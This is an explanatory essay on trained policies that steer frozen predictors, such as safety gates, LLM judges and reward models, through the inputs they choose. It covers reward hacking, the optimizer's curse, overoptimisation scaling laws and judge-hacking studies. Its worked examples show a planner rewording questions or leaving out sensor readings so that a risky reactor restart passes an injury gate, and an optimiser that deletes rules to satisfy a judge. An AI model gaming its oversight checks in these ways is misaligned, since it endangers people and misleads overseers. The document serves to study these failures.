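# Policies steering a frozen predictive model through the inputs they choose

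## A trained policy that consults a predictor with fixed weights

Many AI systems combine a trained predictor with a trained policy. The predictor takes in text, images or instrument readings and outputs probabilities for what is true or what will happen next. The policy chooses actions or writes text, and developers train it by reward, a number that scores each attempt. Both are usually neural networks, which are trained by adjusting their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers often stop adjusting the predictor's weights once it works well, which makes it a frozen predictor, and continue training only the policy that consults it.

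Freezing a predictor's weights fixes the function it computes, but not the input it receives. A language model's input is its whole context, including the question, the background, the proposed action, documents from a search, and any reasoning so far. Its answer depends on all of this, so a policy that chooses the input influences the output. Steering means shifting a frozen predictor's output by choosing its input, whether towards the truth or away from it.

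A planning system at a chemical plant might propose actions, such as restarting a reactor, and earn reward for production. Before each action, a frozen predictor estimates the chance that it will injure someone, and the planner may not proceed if the estimate is 5% or more. The planner's policy writes the question that the predictor answers. It might ask for the chance that restarting reactor 2 at reduced coolant flow injures someone, or it might mention that the crew has completed forty restarts this year without incident and then ask about the forty-first. Both questions concern the same restart under the same conditions, yet the predictor could return 7% for the first and 4% for the second, which would allow the restart. A prediction is convenient if it earns reward or permits a favoured action, whether or not it is true.

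Recent papers propose guards of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a predictor called Scientist AI that would estimate the probability of harm from another AI's candidate action and block the action above a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a more formal version, whose guardrail withholds an output when the predicted log-odds of harm, log(p/(1−p)), exceed those for abstaining by at least a set amount. (If doing nothing carries a 1% risk and the restart 5%, the difference is about 1.65.) Weaker forms already run in software agents. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these agents' world models, which predict what will be observed after a given action. In the simplest safety gate it covers, the agent may commit to an action only if the world model predicts success.

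This arrangement is older than language models. *On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) proposed a small controller that learns by reward to query a much larger world model. The world model's weights stay frozen while the controller learns. In a "sleep phase", the world model then trains again on the recorded history, and the cycle repeats. Schmidhuber's systems of the early 1990s had already trained controllers on futures that a fixed model simulated one time step after another. In the 2015 proposal, the controller would also learn for itself what to feed into the model and what to read from it. The aim was faster learning, and the stated reason for freezing the weights was to avoid instabilities. The controller was free to ignore the model. It could also have a special unit that multiplied the model's sensory input by zero, so that the model received nothing from the environment and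 could be used for "thinking" in other ways. In the chemical plant, such a unit would let the planner cut the model off from the gauge readings.

### Three ways to insulate the predictor

Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the score. Parameter insulation means the gradient from the policy's training signal never changes the predictor's weights. Engineers can arrange this in several ways.

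The simplest approach uses two networks. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026) trains a small language model to write instructions for a larger frozen one. It applies gradients only to the small model and treats the large one as part of the environment. In *RLPE* (2026), the trained model reads a batch of the fixed model's scored answers and writes a better prompt. Its only access to the fixed model is through queries. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), the policy writes new advice for each individual input.

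Storing two networks takes more memory, so other designs keep one frozen base model and give each policy a small add-on called an adapter. The common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The policy uses $W + \Delta W$ in place of the base model's weight matrix $W$, and training changes only $\Delta W$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) puts a population of policies on one frozen model this way, and *Macaron-V1* (2026) trains an agent's adapters by reinforcement learning while the base stays fixed. The original predictor is available only when the policy's adapter is switched off. If someone mistakenly runs the plant's safety question through $W + \Delta W$, the prediction comes from weights that training on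 reward has changed.

The third method uses an operation called stop-gradient to block gradients inside a single joint computation. *FineART* (2026) defines stop-gradient as an operation that returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and has a derivative of zero in the backward pass. The acting part can read the predictor's internal activations, but the gradients that train the acting part stop before reaching the predictor.

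In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) attached an untrained module for continuous robot movements to a model that already understood images and language. When gradients from the module flowed into the older model, the robot followed instructions less well; told to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead. Freezing the older model gave 0% performance because its pretraining had included no robot data. So they blocked the module's gradients but let the older model keep learning from its own prediction task, which means the predictor was insulated from the module but not frozen. The module learned by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, but the gradients are blocked in the same way. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists the technique as a refinement that applies across several families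 of robot models.

### Why keep reward away from the predictor

Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) argues that learning to act depends on something that has learned to predict. Every observation shows which way to adjust a predictor, because whatever happened is what it should have predicted. But after a bad result, a learner that acts does not know which of its many actions was to blame, or what would have followed from a different one. Demski therefore proposes two subsystems, an epistemic one trained for accuracy and an instrumental one trained for reward. The epistemic subsystem has to be "incorruptible", since it provides the corrections for the instrumental one.

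Demski labels the argument conjectural, grants that some reinforcement learning methods avoid part of it, though with noisier learning, and does not much like the conclusion. A useful predictor should focus on what matters, which for the plant's predictor means injuries at this plant today. But what matters is a practical question, and the strict split keeps such questions out. Letting the policy write the questions is an obvious way to restore that relevance, but it reopens a channel from reward to prediction that the split had closed.

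*Reward Is Not Enough* (Byrnes, 2021) uses a story to show what goes wrong without a split between policy and predictor. A designer rebuilds a human brain so that one rule trains all of it. After something very bad happens, the rule changes every connection in whatever way makes the bad thing less likely next time. The test subject, Ned, goes camping, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The rule then makes camping less attractive to Ned, as the designer hoped. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. At the plant, that last change would correspond to a predictor learning to output low injury estimates because low estimates led to reward.

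Insulation prevents reward from changing Ned's visual system, but not from training him to keep his eyes shut. Keeping them shut is an action, so it belongs to the part that reward is supposed to train, and even a perfectly working visual system can't detect a spider without light. In the same way, a planner can leave a worrying sensor reading out of its query, so that the predictor works properly but lacks the evidence.

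Byrnes supports training the parts on different signals but warns that they may "start trying to trick each other". He doesn't think conflict is inevitable, since a person who owns a chess program does not resent it for having the goal of winning at chess. He also doesn't think the danger is new, because the line between an agent and the other algorithms around it is arbitrary, and one part fooling another is the familiar kind of deception. He places the dangerous period in the middle of training, when the planning part is capable enough to undermine the others but does not yet endorse the way it is built.

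Most developers who insulate a predictor do so for practical reasons, not to prevent wishful thinking. Sayana and colleagues point out that the strongest commercial models are available only through an interface that hides their weights, so outside developers cannot train them. Training a prompter of a few billion weights is also far cheaper than training a worker with a trillion. Li and colleagues note that a separate world model can serve many policies, whereas sharing weights makes acting and predicting compete for capacity, "often invisibly".

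### The formal picture

Let $s$ be the situation, for instance the state of the plant and the action under consideration. A policy with weights $\theta$ picks an input $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(x \mid s)$. A predictor with weights $\phi$ reads $x$ and returns $p_\phi(y \mid x)$, the probability of an outcome $y$ such as an injury. Training changes $\theta$ and never $\phi$. If the reward depends on the prediction through some function $u$, the policy maximises

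$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\,u\big(p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

At the plant, $u$ is the value of the plan when the predicted chance of injury is below 0.05, and zero otherwise. The standard gradient for such an objective is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u\big(p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)\right],$$

which in words means: try inputs, see what each one earns, and make the ones that paid more likely. The formula contains no derivative with respect to $\phi$. The trainer needs the predictor's answers and nothing else, which is why query access is enough.

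For example, suppose the policy can word the restart question in three ways, and the predictor returns 7%, 5.5% and 4% for them. The true chance of injury, given everything the plant's instruments and logs show, is 5.5%. At first the policy uses each wording a third of the time, so the average prediction is correct. Only the 4% wording gets the restart approved, so training moves the policy towards it until it uses no other, and the average prediction falls to 4%. The predictor's weights have not changed and the reactor is as dangerous as before, but a restart that the rule should have stopped now goes through every time.

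Whether a policy learns to exploit a predictor's errors depends a lot on where its reward comes from. In *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), an agent typically takes 19 imagined steps in a learned world model before each real move in a game. Only the real score counts as reward, and the paper argues that this stops the agent from exploiting the model's errors. In the 2018 World Models experiment, by contrast, a controller trained on rewards from inside its own simulation. The plant example falls somewhere between the two. Its policy is rewarded for real production, but earns that reward only if the prediction opens the gate. At a true risk of 5.5%, about 94 or 95 restarts in 100 end well, so the lenient wording earns the policy more reward unless the penalty for an injury is very large.

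Systems that learn which queries to make will probably become more common, because agents without this training choose their queries poorly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents often discount the world model's output and grow more confident in their first, mistaken idea. It suggests using reinforcement learning to reward agents for consulting the world model at the right moments and for varying their queries.

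### Steering that informs and steering that misleads

Steering bias measures how far the policy's inputs lead the predictor away from the truth on average:

$$b(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\,p_\phi(y \mid x) - P(y \mid F_s)\right],$$

where $F_s$ stands for the facts available in situation $s$. In the invented example it goes from zero to minus 1.5 percentage points. The facts available include those that the policy left out of its question, so an omission can produce bias as readily as a false statement. The measure has two weaknesses. Errors can cancel: a policy that makes harmless actions look riskier and dangerous ones look safer may score close to zero. A predictor can also be off before any policy touches it, so the policy's own share is the difference from the bias on questions that someone fixed in advance.

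A shift in the output is not by itself evidence of a fault. Suppose the planner adds that a technician replaced the relief valve yesterday, which is true and relevant, and the estimate falls from 8% to the true figure of 3%. The policy has steered the predictor to a convenient prediction and made it more accurate. If the planner instead gets 3% by leaving out that the level sensor has been reading low all week, the prediction is just as convenient but wrong, and someone who sees only the output can't distinguish the two cases.

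A reward that depends on correct answers favours informative wording. Sayana and colleagues scored their prompter against known solutions, and the frozen model's accuracy on a set of logic puzzles called Web of Lies rose from 52.5% to 90.1%. The test had fewer than 50 items, but the gain is far too large to be due to chance. The planner, however, is rewarded for approval and output, which favours any wording that gets a restart approved, whether it informs or misleads.

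A policy can steer the predictor without intending to. The policy with three wordings could be a table of three numbers that doesn't represent injuries, the predictor or persuasion. Training raised the number next to the wording that won approval. A more capable planner might model the predictor and mislead it on purpose, which is the case Byrnes warns about, but the table would already have lowered the estimates at the plant to 4%.

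## Why choosing among inputs biases the predictions

In the restart example, the policy settled on a wording whose answer was too low. Something like this can happen even if the predictor's errors average exactly zero. The policy keeps some answers and discards the rest, so the predictions that reach the gate will still be biased in the policy's favour.

Suppose the planner wants to run a batch at a higher temperature and asks the frozen predictor how likely the batch is to meet its purity target. The true probability, given the plant's records, is 0.50. Each wording of the question returns 0.50 plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The planner tries $n$ wordings and submits the one with the highest answer. If $V_i$ is the answer to wording $i$, the expected value of the submitted answer is

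$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le n} V_i\Big] = 0.50 + 0.10\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. That number is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so the planner reports about 0.65, 0.75 and 0.82 on average. A wording picked at random would average 0.50. If the plant runs only batches with a predicted chance of at least 0.70, a random wording gets this one approved about 2% of the time. The best of 10 wordings succeeds about 21% of the time and the best of 100 about 90%.

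The planner here has learned nothing about the predictor. It only tried different wordings and kept the best result. When a lower prediction counts as better, as with injuries, the same selection pushes the estimate down.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and proved it for decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and a client takes the one with the highest estimate. The proof takes one line, as Ben-Haim (2019) sets it out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$, let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate, and let $k$ be the option that is really best. Then

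$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_k - \mu_k.$$

The first step holds because no option is truly better than $k$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. Option $k$ is the best whatever the estimates are, so its error averages zero. The error of the chosen option therefore averages zero or more.

Choosing among wordings of a single question is close to the worst case, because they all share one true value and any apparent gain from choosing among them is error. Choosing among different plans is less harmful, because the search also finds plans that really are better. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with estimates whose errors had a standard deviation of one. When the true values were equal, the highest estimate was on average 0.85 above the true value. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts this bias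 at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for one standard deviation because of a mistake in the simulation.

The same bias appears when analysts use an estimated model to judge how well a decision rule would have performed. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study it in refugee matching and warn that such evaluations overstate the rule's performance.

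### When shrinking the estimate works

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior, meaning a distribution for the true values before the estimates come in. If the true values are normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate has an error with standard deviation $s$, the corrected value is

$$m + b\,(V - m), \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

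The correction shrinks noisy estimates heavily toward the mean and barely changes precise ones. *SAGE* (2026) applies it to a system that searches for better prompts and tests the candidates on live traffic. The prompts' true effects had a mean of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the typical measurement error was 3.05%, which gives a factor $b$ of about 0.28. A measured improvement of 5% would therefore be corrected to about 2.1%.

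Shrinking the estimates can also change which option ranks highest. A commenter under the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins with estimates written on the lids. One estimate was 50 and was exact. The other nine could be off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest of them was 60. All nine of those boxes held 45 coins, so the box marked 60 held fewer than the box marked 50.

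The correction removes the bias completely if the prior and the error sizes are right and the calculation uses everything that the selection used. The winner's own estimate is enough for separate options with independent true values, but not for different wordings of one question, which share one true value. Suppose the prior for the batch has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10, so that $b$ is one half. A gate that receives only the best of 1,000 answers, 0.82, would correct it to 0.66, which is still far too high. A gate that receives all 1,000 answers would average them and get about 0.50. A gate that receives one query and has no record of how many the policy discarded can't make the right correction.

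The prior is hard to get right, as several commenters under the blog post objected. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that Bayesian estimates depend on the prior, and arguably more so after selection. They give each experiment its own shrinkage factor, a method that Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) develop in a longer paper of the same title. In tests at Meta, this reduced the bias even when the modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the aim of picking the best option from the aim of knowing how good the picked option is. A safety gate has the second aim. Shrinking every estimate by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, but it can bring the winner below the threshold.

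Correlated errors weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, choosing the option with the higher estimate means choosing an overestimate 75% of the time. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the choice adds no bias. For the batch, suppose the errors of any two wordings have a correlation of 0.8. The factor 0.10 in the first formula then becomes $0.10\sqrt{1-0.8}$, or about 0.045, and the best of 100 wordings averages 0.61 instead of 0.75. A predictor that gives much the same answer however the question is phrased is therefore harder to steer by rephrasing. But the shared part of the error remains, and a planner that also chooses which batch to propose can select on that.

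### What training adds to random search

Random search has to start again with each question, using 100 wordings to gain 0.25 on one batch and another 100 to gain as much on the next. But a frozen predictor's errors come from features of the input, and a feature that raises the answer for one batch may well raise it for others. Mentioning the crew's good record could be one such feature. Training can find it once, and the policy can then use it on every later question with a single query. The policy therefore benefits when errors are correlated across questions, although correlation across wordings of the same question hinders it.

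In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how a policy arrives at a particular error. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to solve mathematics problems. The only reward came from a judge, a model that predicts whether an answer is correct or would be approved. Each judge compared the policy's answers with a reference. They trained the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the policy writes a group of answers to each problem and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

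Training can reinforce a judge's flaw only if the policy produces the relevant kind of answer and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore measured, before training, how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of empty answer and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They call the product of these two rates exposure. In 12 of 36 main runs with seven judges, the policy came to exploit a flaw, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The kind of answer that the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6 of those 12 runs, and the kind that the policy produced most often came first in only 2. Before a flaw took hold, the policy had received between 234 and 804 rewards for exploiting it.

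The policy produced these answers so rarely on its own that the researchers had to plant them in its earlier training data, and the control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which error a policy settles on, but much weaker evidence about how soon a policy would find one without planted answers.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. When correct answers are scarce, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only rewarded one in its group, and GRPO gives it about 2.6 times the weight it would get on an easy problem. A planner whose accurate questions rarely pass the gate would be in a similar position, since most of its approvals would come from the predictor's mistakes. In six runs, the policy later began exploiting a second flaw that the judge accepted more often than the first.

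### Overoptimisation and its scaling laws

The best measurements of what happens when a policy trains against a fixed predictor come from experiments with judges and reward models. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In both cases the policy chooses what the predictor reads, because the input contains the policy's own answer. Unlike a planner that rewords one question, the policy also changes what is being predicted, so some of the rise in score can be real improvement.

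Overoptimisation is training against an imperfect predictor so far that its score keeps rising while the real result stalls or worsens. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced the classic measurements with models from the GPT-3 series. Human ratings were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights supplied the ratings instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

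They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. To measure how far either had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

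$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast the real score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast that gain shrinks. Under best-of-$n$, the real score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Further search makes the answers worse while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

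Larger proxies and more training data both raised the peak gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked after moving almost the same distance from the starting policy, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Penalising that movement had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

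The optimizer's curse explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. The expected gold score is then the proxy's score shrunk by the factor $b$ from above, with the variance of the gold score in place of $\tau^2$ and the variance of the noise in place of $s^2$. The gold score would fall short of the proxy's score but would keep rising with it. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise and then fall, so the errors can't all have been noise of that kind. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits. Strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the predictor's training data, where the score depends more on surface features than on quality. The predictor's errors, which were small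 on ordinary answers, therefore become large on the answers the policy ends up writing.

A newer result adds the amount of training data to the law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that a policy can't improve the true score by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They checked the law with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons, and the square-root form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the data, more optimisation can't buy more real improvement and risks overoptimisation. They liken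 the task to choosing among random normal draws with the help of noisy comparisons, which is nearly the planner's situation with its wordings.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Gao and colleagues' policies improved before they got worse, but policies trained against a language model that judges without a reference answer may not improve even at first. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution and predicted whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the judge's rescaled probability of "yes". Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with 64 answers per step and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

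The study compares two explanations of how fast and how far a policy comes to exploit its judge. The first is that this depends on the gap in capability between judge and policy, so a judge far ahead of the policy is safe. The second is that it depends only on the judge's own quality. To separate them, Wang tested 12 pairings of the two policies with eight judges, running each two to four times.

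Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC at the start of training. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Wang fixed each judge's acceptance threshold at the score where it accepted 80% of correct answers. The fooled fraction is the rise in the share of wrong answers accepted, divided by the largest rise possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table gives the averages for each pairing. Before training, the smaller policy solved 33% of the test problems and the larger one 61%.

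| Judge (billions of weights) | Policy | Judge's AUC at start | Steps until 30% fooled | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.5 | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 0.5 | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.5 | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.5 | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.5 | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
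| OLMo 2 (1) | 0.5 | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 0.5 | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 1.5 | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 1.5 | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 1.5 | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 1.5 | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 1.5 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 47% |

No pairing ever improved the policy's accuracy on the test problems by more than 4 percentage points on average, and most ended with lower accuracy than they started with. Meanwhile, the judges accepted more and more of the policies' answers. Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang replaced the judge with the true answers and changed nothing else, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge had prevented that policy from learning. The smaller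 policy gained only 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

Someone watching the training logs could have missed this, because accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in some cases by more than 20 points. In the four rising pairings that Wang checked, most of the increase came from the policy more consistently giving the answers it was already most likely to give, without solving noticeably more problems.

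The evidence favours the judge's quality over the gap as the explanation for exploitation, more firmly for how far it goes than for how fast. The fraction fooled late in training had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) but only −0.30 with the gap, with an interval that includes zero. Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance. One compared the 0.5-billion policy paired with the 3-billion Qwen judge to the 1.5-billion policy paired with the 7-billion one. The first pairing had the larger gap, so its judge should have taken at least as long to reach the 50% mark, but it got there 3.5 times sooner. The second comparison came out the same way.

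These comparisons are inconclusive. The study defines the gap as the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both converted to log-odds, so with only two policies the gap and the AUC rise and fall almost together, and 12 pairings are too few to separate their correlations. The study also has no clear case of a judge much weaker than its policy. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion weights, solved about as many problems as the policy it judged.

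The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary schoolwork. Wang read 220 of them with the help of an AI agent. In 127, the first mistake was a wrong plan, such as a missing step. Another 54 had arithmetic slips, and 28 misread a number. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one answer in which every line was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. The accepted wrong answers were not longer than the rejected ones, so a filter for strange or padded text would not have caught them.

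### Optimisers outside the laboratory

An optimiser can exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on several months of running loops, mostly for contract review, in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version that a judge scores best. One judge compared the agent's written explanations with reference explanations and heavily favoured certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the instructions so that every explanation was full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. Wahi's test sets held between 9 and 100 cases, so the percentages are rough, but the rise is too large to be an accident of a few cases.

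The loop also made existing mistakes worse. A data error had marked a contract without its required tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge scored this as a false alarm, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions and the agent lost that skill. In a fixed test, the same wrong label would only have lowered the score by one point.

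True statements can also raise a score without improving the answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran a training method whose reward mainly counted the evidence-supported claims in an answer. The reward rose as the answers filled with supported but irrelevant claims. Accuracy rose only from 3.4% to 5.2% on a set of short factual questions and dropped sharply on another set, TruthfulQA.

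### Would a better predictor solve the problem?

Because steering exploits the predictor's errors, a more accurate predictor should reduce the bias, and the arithmetic partly supports this. The bias from blind search is proportional to the size of the errors but grows very slowly with the number of wordings. If the standard deviation in the batch example were 0.05 instead of 0.10, the planner would need nearly 600 wordings to reach the 0.65 it previously reached with 10. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models remained reliable under more optimization, and within each of Wang's model families the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

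But accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to accuracy on the inputs that a policy will choose. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version of the same size that had extra training as a verifier. The verifier was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The verifier was better at grading real attempts but worse at rejecting answers with no content. Across their four core judges, predicting that the less accurate judge was more likely to be exploited was worse than guessing. Accuracy was a better guide for Wang's judges, perhaps because they had no extra training of this kind. Size was not a reliable guide across model families either. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion weights, the fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

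Even Wang's best judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start of training and 47% late in training. All of these judges are very small by present standards and answered without reasoning first, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a frontier model would fail. But they show that a judge can be much better than its policy at the task and still accept a growing share of its wrong answers during training.

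Under Aouad and colleagues' law, the real improvement that a reward model's training data can support grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the improvement therefore requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

Combining several predictors helps only where their errors differ. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a policy against three judges at once and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in true accuracy. A larger judge not used in training was also fooled more often, with the rate rising from 56% to 85%. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a related failure that occurs when the judges are all uncertain about some kind of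 answer. The trained model learns to refuse to answer, and using a jury of judges doesn't remove the problem.

Changing the judge's task may help more than making the judge larger. When Zhou had the same judge commit to its own answer before grading the candidate, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers in an audit of 128 problems. This requires a judge that can solve the problem itself. Wahi tried to improve a judge of code quality over six rounds. Four rounds of better grading instructions did not help, but then asking for the reasons before the score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi considers this the one change that worked. However, the test covered only 54 code repositories, and most of the reference scores came from another model. The baseline matched the reference score on 25 repositories and the best version matched on 28, and choosing the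 best of six rounds can itself produce an optimizer's curse.

Developers could also keep correcting the predictor while the policy trains. Huang, Xia and colleagues (*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, 2026) point out that a fixed reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers the model learned from. Their reward model takes the policy's internal activations as input and updates part of its weights at every step, which raised the policy's win rate on a standard test of chat answers by 5 to 8 points. The updates rely only on the reward model's own ranking of the policy's latest answers, without new human judgements. This may be worthwhile for a reward model, but a safety predictor trained this way would no longer be frozen, and the policy's outputs would shape its weights.

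## Prompts and how far they can move a model with fixed weights

The restart and batch examples assumed that a new wording can shift a frozen predictor's answer by several percentage points. How far the answer can shift depends on how a language model processes its input. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention layers mix information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately. Both kinds of layer use the same weights for every text, but the vectors they process differ.

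For each token, an attention layer scores the tokens that come before it (and the token itself), converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the tokens' contributions by those shares. Suppose the planner puts a sentence about the crew's good record in front of its restart question. At some token of the question, the layer's output used to be $a$. The new sentence now takes a share $\lambda$ of the attention and contributes an average vector $p$, so the output becomes

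$$(1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,p = a + d, \qquad d = \lambda\,(p - a).$$

The new sentence moves the output towards $p$, and moves it further the more attention the sentence gets. The next feed-forward layer receives $a+d$ instead of $a$, and the difference passes through the later layers to the predicted probabilities. In those later layers the question's own vectors have changed too, because earlier layers have mixed the new sentence into them.

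### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, studies where an input signal can drive a system. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, apply it to prompts. They start from a fixed text $x_0$ and ask what the model can be made to write next if someone puts a prompt $u$ in front of it. The reachable output set for prompts of up to $k$ tokens is

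$$R^k(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \text{ makes the model continue } u + x_0 \text{ with } y\,\}.$$

The model always picks its most likely next token, so its output is deterministic. The definition excludes the trivial case in which the controller writes $y$ itself. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of texts and targets if prompts of $k$ tokens can produce all but at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets.

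The experiments used three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which have 7 to 40 billion weights. The researchers took short passages from Wikipedia, picked a target for the next token and searched for a prompt of at most 10 tokens that would make the model produce it.

| Target token | Share reached with up to 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the passage | over 97% in every model |
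| One of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely | over 85% in every model |
| A token from a random place in the model's ranking | 46% in Falcon-7b |

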